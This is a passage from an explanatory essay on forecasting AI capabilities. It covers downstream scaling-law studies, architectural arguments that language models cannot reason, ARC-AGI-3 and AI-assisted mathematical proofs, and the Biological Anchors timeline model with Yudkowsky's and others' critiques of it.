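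Researchers have since tried several general methods, including a two-step fit. They first use compute to predict either the model's loss or the probability it gives to the correct answers. Then they use a second curve, usually S-shaped, to convert that prediction into a test score. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models.

The curve that converts loss to test scores can turn a small error in the loss forecast into a noticeable error in the predicted score. Suppose the score on a hypothetical test rises from 34% to 91% as loss falls from 1.1 to 0.9. Near the middle of that range, a loss forecast that is 1% too low makes the predicted score nearly four points too high.

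In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared two-step fits with direct ones. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple, using a fixed recipe. Their direct formula has the same form as OpenAI's for HumanEval, with accuracy in place of the pass rate. They rescaled multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

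| Method | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 2.0% |
| Direct, power law with one bend | 2.7% |
| Two steps, S-shaped second curve | 6.4% |
| Two steps, straight second line | 6.7% |

A relative error of 2% means predicting 49% or 51% for a true score of 50%. The size of the advantage is a little uncertain, because the direct power law has an average error of 4.7% over a longer list of twelve benchmarks in the same paper. The average is 1.9% on the six multiple-choice tests and 7.5% on the six that require models to produce their own answer. The largest error, 13.4%, is on a coding test. Producing an answer is closer to the work people want from AI systems, so the headline figure probably overstates the method's accuracy on that work.

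Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Models they trained only on ordinary web text stayed at chance in mathematics and coding, so compute alone would not have predicted those scores. They tested models only before post-training.

### Evidence from models that others have trained

Forecasters can avoid the cost of training a whole family of models by fitting observational laws to test scores and estimates of training compute for public models from many developers. The curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted for the top 2% of post-trained models are a large example.

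Their results suggest that the best achievable score is easier to predict than the score of any particular model. Before post-training, models trained with more compute often scored lower than models trained with less, but the upper limit for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. The gap between pretrained models and this limit was small on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but large in competition mathematics and instruction-following. A forecast based only on pretraining would therefore be reasonably accurate for knowledge but poor for mathematics.

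### Letting a network learn the curves

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict task scores instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on records of 144 training runs, with scores on 66 tasks at many points in each run. For a new model, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training and predicts the rest. It also receives the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens in a sample of text, whereas the usual loss figure is a single average.

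Its mean error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to loss. Hu and colleagues even gave those curves the true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The errors on four of the benchmarks, in percentage points, show where the improvement came from:

| Benchmark | Always predicting the average score | S-shaped curve from true loss | Network with earlier scores only | Network with token probabilities too |
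|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On MMLU, a forecaster who knew the exact future loss would hardly have beaten one who always guessed the average. The model's own earlier scores accounted for about 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped curves. A network that uses only those scores is in effect a sophisticated way of extending a trend line. The other 10% came from the token probabilities, which require detailed access to the model's outputs.

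The network learned from models with at most 1 billion parameters, but it beat the curves on models with up to 12 billion and on one with a partly different architecture. It also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves. However, it needs data from the first fifth of a run to predict the rest. It can therefore help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it cannot forecast a model's performance before its training begins. Another limitation is that all 66 tasks have a fixed set of answers.

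Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a measure that forecasts test scores better than loss does. They measured how well each model predicted, token by token, solutions written by stronger models. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps of a written solution. They built a combined score from 80 such measures using some benchmarks, and tested it on others.

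The score's rankings of 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The figure for loss on ordinary web text was 0.36. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues predicted accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. These results partly provide the useful smooth measure that Wei had found missing, although the ranking test compares models that already exist.

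### Why other studies find scores unpredictable

Some researchers have had much less success predicting test scores from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a simple relation between loss and average performance. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed such a relation closely. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

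Small choices in an experiment could change its result. When Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two bodies of text, which training text came out better for a reading task depended on which separate text they used to measure loss. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. In the second study, scores on a test of yes-or-no questions seemed to show no trend, only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

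The 39% counts tasks that fit one simple kind of curve, so it isn't the share of abilities that anyone can predict. Lourie and colleagues classed sharp S-shaped rises as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but Krajewski and colleagues' formula can bend in this way. Lourie and both co-authors later worked on the learned network, which assumes no particular shape. It did much better, so part of the unreliability came from the curve and not from the models.

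Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities that models give to wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a later paper by Schaeffer and others. Suppose that a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.10 to 0.30, but raises the probability of a wrong one from 0.05 to 0.35. The model now gets the question wrong, even though the probability of the right option has tripled. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, and the loss on the correct text doesn't measure them.

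It is often hard to tell whether two studies disagree because of their models or their calculations. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. Still, the designs of the main studies explain much of the difference between the optimists and the pessimists:

| Study | Tasks | Training recipe | Increase in compute |
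|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One coding test, without its hardest problems | Fixed | At least 1,000-fold |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 popular benchmarks, using runs above chance | Fixed | Up to 6.7-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best scores on 6 benchmarks | Varied | None beyond the range already seen |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks with fixed answers | Varied, but with early scores from each run | Up to 5-fold |
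| Lourie and colleagues | 46 tasks, each judged separately | Several bodies of text | A test of fit, with no forecast |

Task choice matters because average scores change more smoothly with scale than scores on individual questions. A benchmark score may rise steadily even though larger models do worse on some of the questions, as OpenAI noticed with individual HumanEval problems. Keeping the training recipe fixed helps for the same reason it does in forecasts of loss. OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation, far longer than the others, depended on both a fixed recipe and a careful selection of problems.

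These conditions are hardest to meet for the abilities that matter most to people outside the laboratory, such as a dangerous skill that no current model has. Every existing model scores at chance on a test of that skill, so Krajewski and colleagues' five-point rule would leave no runs to fit.

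## Predictions from architecture about what language models cannot do

Some researchers have argued from the design of language models that certain abilities will never appear, however large the models become. Most of their arguments start from one of two facts. The first is that language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token, add it to the text so far, and use the longer text to produce the next. The second is that nearly all of them are transformers, a type of network whose fixed number of layers limits how much calculation it can do for each token.

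### Errors that compound

The best-known forecaster of this kind is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta for many years. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that autoregressive language models "are doomed".

If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing can bring it back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, as with the all-or-nothing scores that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. When e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens only 0.004%. LeCun called this decline "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts in which he accepted that training can make e smaller, but this only slows the decline. With e at 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every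 700 tokens instead of every 70.

The algebra is right, so the forecast depends on its premises. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists them: the error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

Independence matters a good deal. Imagine a model that makes no errors on 90% of questions and gets one token in ten wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of its 1,000-token answers are entirely correct. Real errors probably do cluster somewhat like this, since a model that knows a subject well is likely to get most of the answer right. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

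Recovery matters even more. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, worked out what happens if a model that has gone wrong has some chance, c, of getting back on track at each step. In the long run, its probability of being on track settles at c / (c + e). With e at 1%, this gives:

| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
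| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |

Dziri and colleagues assumed that c, the chance of recovering from an error, is far smaller than e, the chance of making one, because a calculation with a wrong number in it will seldom reach the right answer by luck. This is reasonable for a model that never checks its work, but c is much larger for a model that rereads its working and redoes bad steps, or that uses a program to reject wrong ones. LeCun's forecast therefore depended on the value of c, which he had assumed to be zero. Miranda proposes measuring which formula fits real systems, but reports no measurements.

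### Physical facts that nobody writes down

LeCun made a more concrete prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. If someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

By the following year, chatbots were answering this question correctly, including some trained only on text. One example proves little, particularly since the models could have been trained on text of the interview, but they could also answer the same question about other objects.

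The mistake was to assume that a model can't learn something from text unless some text explains it. Stories about waiters with trays and drinks spilling in moving cars never state the rule, but a model that has learned it will predict the next word of such stories better, so pretraining encourages the model to learn it.

LeCun later supported the argument with a calculation. A language model of the time was trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, which comes to 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, or more than 50 times as much. Children do receive far more raw data, but one second of vision looks much like the next, and a count of bytes doesn't show which abilities need the extra data.

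His wider claim was about machines that act in the physical world. He noted in his slides that a ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in minutes, and that no robot could do so in 2024. A chatbot's correct answer about what happens to objects on a table when someone pushes it doesn't show that the chatbot could control a robot's arm, so this claim needs a separate test.

### What one pass can compute

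Mathematicians have proved more exact limits on transformers. One example involves tracking a ball under one of five cups while someone calls out a long series of swaps. A person can update the ball's position after each swap, but a transformer that must answer at once has only a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier theorems about transformers that answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. Such transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC^0. These are problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, though the circuits may get wider and may use gates that take a majority vote. Most theorists believe that tracking cups through a shuffle of any length and checking whether a route exists through a network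 of one-way streets are both outside this class, but nobody has proved it for either problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much further a transformer can go if it writes intermediate steps before answering. The results depend on how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC^0 |
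| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n^2 | The one-way streets as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is itself a fixed power of n |

Written steps help because each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text works as a memory. In the cups example, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, and each update is easy enough for one pass. The general proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one machine step per token. The proof uses a slightly modified transformer and shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026)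 describes a similar result for networks that calculate with limited precision.

This weakens another of LeCun's arguments. In his slides, he wrote that language models "do not really reason", partly because the number of computational steps between input and output is constant. The number is constant for each token, but a model can produce as many tokens as the problem needs. Merrill and Sabharwal published their result in October 2023, five months before the Harvard lecture and nearly a year before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. A forecaster who knew the theorem had good reason to expect gains from letting models write out more steps, but no way to calculate the size or timing of those gains.

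Even for a model that answers immediately, the theorems have little bearing on typical tasks. They concern inputs of unlimited length, and by their standard a network fails if it gets a single input wrong. Any given transformer presumably fails on some long enough shuffle, but that shuffle may be far longer than anyone would type. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If each round took one layer, 20 layers would be enough for about a million swaps.

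The theorems also failed to predict many of the mistakes that models did make. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that every task in their study belongs to a class of problems that transformers can solve in principle. The models failed at these tasks anyway, so the cause must have been what the models had learned.

### Multiplication, planning and puzzles

Other researchers looked for limits by experiment. In 2023, GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell towards zero with longer numbers. Dziri and colleagues tried to teach GPT-3 to multiply by training it on about 1.8 million examples. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on worked solutions. They then kept training long after the scores had levelled off, at a cost of $90,000, but the model did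 not improve on the larger problems.

When GPT-3 correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size it had not trained on, its intermediate steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen. They also argued that the autoregressive design was a fundamental obstacle that asking for step-by-step solutions could not remove.

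The experiments are good evidence about the models of 2023, but the forecast for later models had much weaker support because it assumed that models rarely recover from errors. Dziri and colleagues had trained GPT-3 to imitate worked solutions but had not tried rewarding it for correct final answers, as companies later did with reasoning models. They did recommend combining transformers with planning modules or with methods that revise a first attempt, so they did not rule out better systems.

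Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning, reached a similar view from tasks such as rearranging stacks of blocks. In the Harvard slides, LeCun cited a 2022 paper from Kambhampati's group, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. In 2024 the group tested o1 and found it much better than earlier models, according to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

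That Apple paper applied the sceptical argument to reasoning models themselves. Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. For instance, in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves). As the puzzles got harder, every model's accuracy eventually fell to near zero on all four.

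Two other results surprised Shojaee and colleagues. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less working, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. The models also failed at about the same difficulty even when given the solution procedure. The researchers suggested that current methods might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

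*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which the model Claude Opus wrote, attributes the models' failures to the tests. It argues that the models had to write out very long lists of moves and partly recognised that they would run out of space. It also points out that some of the puzzles were impossible, such as getting six or more pairs of people across a river, under certain restrictions, in a boat that holds three.

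Both objections are correct, but they don't explain all the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, a full solution for 13 disks would need some 82,000, which is over the 64,000 limit, but one for eight disks would need only about 2,600. Claude also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. So the models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand.

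Compounding errors could account for part of this, since an error rate of 0.5% per move would spoil about 72% of 255-move solutions. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 disks and only after more than 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity also matters, and that large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They also acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning. The results do not show that a system that can write and run a short program would fail at the same point.

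### The ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike those it has seen, so memorised patterns should be of little use. According to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, models had almost mastered the second version when the third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it.

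At first the leading models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that understood the immediate effect of an action but built a false picture of the game around it. Scores then rose within months, as The Decoder and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* report:

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
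| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden working between requests and compresses long conversations. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so most of the gain came from keeping more in memory. A prediction based on the network alone would not have accounted for this gain.

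Before the launch, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, also predicted that models would need many more actions than people to learn a game, even if they eventually solved it. It had set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public. Less than a year after the forecast, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

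They do not regard Astra as having reached general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Runs were also expensive. The best score cost $19,000, while human players cost roughly $13 per game attempted.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics is the hardest test so far of the predicted limits, because a proof can involve a very long chain of steps and one false step can ruin it. LeCun's slides listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good for.

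That happened two years and eight months later. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, recounts the events. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of solutions to other open questions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A week earlier, forecasters had predicted a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

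The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers. Aaronson's (2026) ironic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, refers to a well-known 2021 description of language models as systems that merely stitch words together.

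The premises of LeCun's formula fit this case badly. If a line takes ten tokens, the proof has about 174 million tokens. Without any correction, the model would need an error rate of about one in 250 million tokens to have even a 50% chance of getting them all right. Claude need not be that accurate, because Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow and the model can try again. The chance of recovery is therefore high, and errors need not build up.

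In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had achieved it alone. He stressed that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months, and he thought current AI could not have done it without that guidance. This is a fair limit on what the proof shows about independent research, but it gives little support to the architectural arguments, which concerned whether such models could produce long, correct reasoning at all. The proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written, as Williams points out, and Alpöge plainly didn't supply it line by line.

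De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, and that these proofs do not. Mathematicians may well agree, but the objection is about the value of the results, and the earlier forecasts were about whether models could produce them.

### How well the sceptics' replies hold up

A sceptic can answer that the predictions were about pure next-token predictors, models that had learned only to imitate text and had to answer without checking. This is a good defence of Dziri and colleagues and of Kambhampati's early work, since both tested such models and reported real weaknesses. It works less well for LeCun. PPC Land reported that at a seminar in September 2025, a year after the first reasoning models, he repeated that autoregressive models "are doomed". The defence does not apply to Shojaee and colleagues, who tested reasoning models.

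A related reply is that the systems have changed so much that the old predictions no longer apply. Companies have added a great deal, including reinforcement learning, software tools and better memory. Marcus has some claim to credit, because he has long argued that neural networks need to work together with systems that follow explicit rules, and Lean is such a system. LeCun has less, because his slides recommended abandoning generative models and largely abandoning reinforcement learning, while the companies kept generative models and greatly expanded reinforcement learning. As far as outsiders know, though, the leading models still write one token after another.

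The reply also makes the predictions less useful. "A model of this design, working alone, will fail at this task" is a conditional forecast, and several of the sceptics' forecasts were roughly right in that form. People who wanted to know what AI would do by 2026 needed a forecast with a date, and it had to allow for engineers working around each weakness. The architectural arguments included no estimate of how long those workarounds would take.

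Some sceptics say that AI still learns poorly from few examples. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against this for small games, because it learned the rules in fewer actions than most people did. But it had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of text. LeCun estimates that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the training text of a 2024 model. Whether Astra learns efficiently therefore depends on whether one counts what it learned before it saw the new game.

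The claim about the physical world has held up best, mainly because hardly any of the evidence tests it. Proofs and ARC's games have exact rules, and a program can immediately check whether a move is legal. A robot clearing a table has to handle slippery plates and half-full glasses, and it can't undo a breakage and try again.

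## The Biological Anchors forecast and the growth of compute

The arguments from architecture did not include dates. The best-known attempt to calculate a date from technical facts is *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), now called Biological Anchors. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked in what year a developer could first afford the compute to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

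At its simplest, the method is to estimate how far available compute falls short of what is needed and how many years of growth would close the gap. Cotra's model has four inputs: the compute a transformative model would need with 2020 methods, algorithmic progress, the price of computation, and the amount a developer is willing to spend.

### The anchors

Nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would need. Cotra reasoned that the human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing a brain might indicate how much a machine would need. The anchors are different ways to count that computation.

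The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one human brain performs as it grows up. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP a second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. That is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, so if the anchor were right, some ordinary model would soon have become transformative by accident. Cotra raised the figure considerably, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and gave the anchor little weight.

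The evolution anchor estimates the computation performed by every animal with neurons that has ever lived. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with about 10^20 animals alive at a time. If each animal performs 10^5 FLOP a second, the total is 10^41 FLOP. The typical animal in this estimate is a nematode worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly change the result.

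For three more anchors, Cotra imagined training a neural network as powerful as a brain. She allowed it 10^16 FLOP a second, ten times the figure for the brain, which suggests about 10^15 parameters. She used scaling laws to estimate the training compute at roughly H × 10^30 FLOP, where H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour helped. For a person, the horizon is about a second when playing a slot machine and may be ten years when founding a company. Cotra did not know which of these is closer to what a transformative model must learn, so she used short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor assumes a long horizon and far fewer parameters, one for each byte of the human genome.

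| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. (The medians come from a visual summary by Epoch AI, and the weights from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Epoch AI's summary has the weights of the short and long horizons the other way round.)

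### From compute to a year

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra expected the price to halve every 2.5 years. She expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years.

With these assumptions, we can roughly estimate when a single anchor's requirement could be met. The table starts with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP, as in the genome anchor, and halves it every 2.5 years.

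| Year | Compute still needed (FLOP) | Cost | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10^32 | $625 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 6.3 × 10^31 | $39 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10^31 | $2.4 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 3.9 × 10^30 | $153 billion | $181 billion |

The budget overtakes the cost just before 2040. Higher anchors give later dates, especially once spending reaches its ceiling. The average across all the anchors was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that the results were close to her all-things-considered view at the time.

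She also published a cautious and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists their results for 2036 as 2% and 45%, against a best guess of 18%. A reader who took only the median from the report therefore missed a lot of uncertainty that she had acknowledged.

### What happened to the inputs

By 2026 few forecasters still expected transformative AI to take until the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s and looks for the source of the error. He relies on John Crox, who in 2025 compared the assumptions of Tom Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson had extended Cotra's model to account for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

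The comparison uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as fast as they had expected effective compute to grow, and algorithmic progress multiplied that by 3.0. Their forecasts of spending and prices were close, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they did not allow for longer training runs, and they expected algorithmic progress of only about 1.3-fold a year.

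Alexander describes the original gap as about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Dividing it by different growth rates shows how much each error mattered:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As first assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only training compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
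| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the wait ends in 2042 at the first pace and in 2032 at the last. The full model gave a later date than 2042 because it projected slower growth in spending after 2025 and gave weight to some much larger gaps. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months, or improving about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something so broad. Even without that adjustment, her figure would have been far too low, so most of the error came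 from using AlexNet as the guide.

The forecast itself could still be right. By Cotra's demanding definition, transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, and her model gave it only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. So far observers can check only the model's inputs, and Cotra's were more accurate than some alternatives. Generalist forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected slower progress overall, and using their figures would have moved the model's median to about 2090.

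Some of the anchors are becoming testable too. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year for six years from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest models now use about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. The lifetime anchor looks too low, since this is well above it. The short-horizon anchor is about 200 times higher than the current level, and models would reach it in a little over two years at the same pace.

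### Whether the anchors carry any information

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach worthless. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on when supercomputers would match that speed. Supercomputers that powerful arrived in 2008, but human-level AI had not been built by 2010.

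Yudkowsky argued that brains and programs use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount a program needs. He compared computation with electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, researchers still lack the knowledge to build it. The more they know, the less hardware they need, and neither brain measurements nor chip prices show how fast their knowledge will grow.

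Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that he would take seriously a forecast based on the power used for computing if AI performance improved systematically with that power and no better measure were available. Compute meets those conditions much better than power does. Scaling laws support him on systematic improvement, since more compute reliably lowers a model's loss. But the method also assumes that a network with as much compute as a brain will have a brain's abilities, which scaling laws don't show.

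Karnofsky made a more modest claim for the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes. He argued that if blind evolution produced intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, engineers can presumably manage with less, so the anchors at least put an upper limit on how long the wait could be. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a limit holds only if the imagined training method works. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to human size would plateau at about the level of "GPT-4", which did not yet exist. That specific doubt about scaling has held up less well than Cotra's confidence in it, because developers have gone far beyond GPT-4 with models that still start from next-token pretraining. Nobody has run exactly the experiment he described, though, since methods keep changing.

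Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would look for the cheapest and quickest route and would probably find a better one than scaling up the methods of 2020. The imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that a new approach might need more compute, as deep learning had needed far more than Moravec expected. Yudkowsky agreed that this objection had some merit, but he separated two claims. He thought that the anchors provided almost no information about when AI would arrive, and he expected it earlier because of his own understanding of the field.

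He also cited Platt's law, a joking rule that people always predict strong AI in thirty years, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts. A line fitted to all of them matched the rule poorly. When Barnett dropped every prediction beyond 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the match improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Even a good match would only have been a reason to suspect Cotra's forecast, because it would not have shown which of her inputs was wrong.

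When the argument resumed in 2026, Alexander granted that Yudkowsky had been basically right to expect earlier dates. But he pointed out that the new paradigm had not appeared, and that progress had come from scaling up much the same methods. He counted one recent break in the trend, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and thought it too small to explain an error of twenty years.

Critics answered that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times more training compute than the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed much of the improvement. Cotra's defenders replied that long reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

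A deeper disagreement is about rough estimates in general. If a calculation multiplies five guesses and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. This only works when every guess has some connection to the real quantity, and the critics thought the nematodes showed that Cotra's guesses had lost that connection. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the most plausible anchor, which lies between them, gives almost the same date by itself. This means the nematodes did little harm, but the middle anchor could still be wrong.

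Yudkowsky deserves credit for getting the direction right, but he refused to name a year and gave no growth rate that anyone could check. Cotra's date may turn out to be less accurate than his hunch, but her model was more useful afterwards because Crox and Alexander could find the number that was furthest off and replace it.

### Which inputs decide the answer

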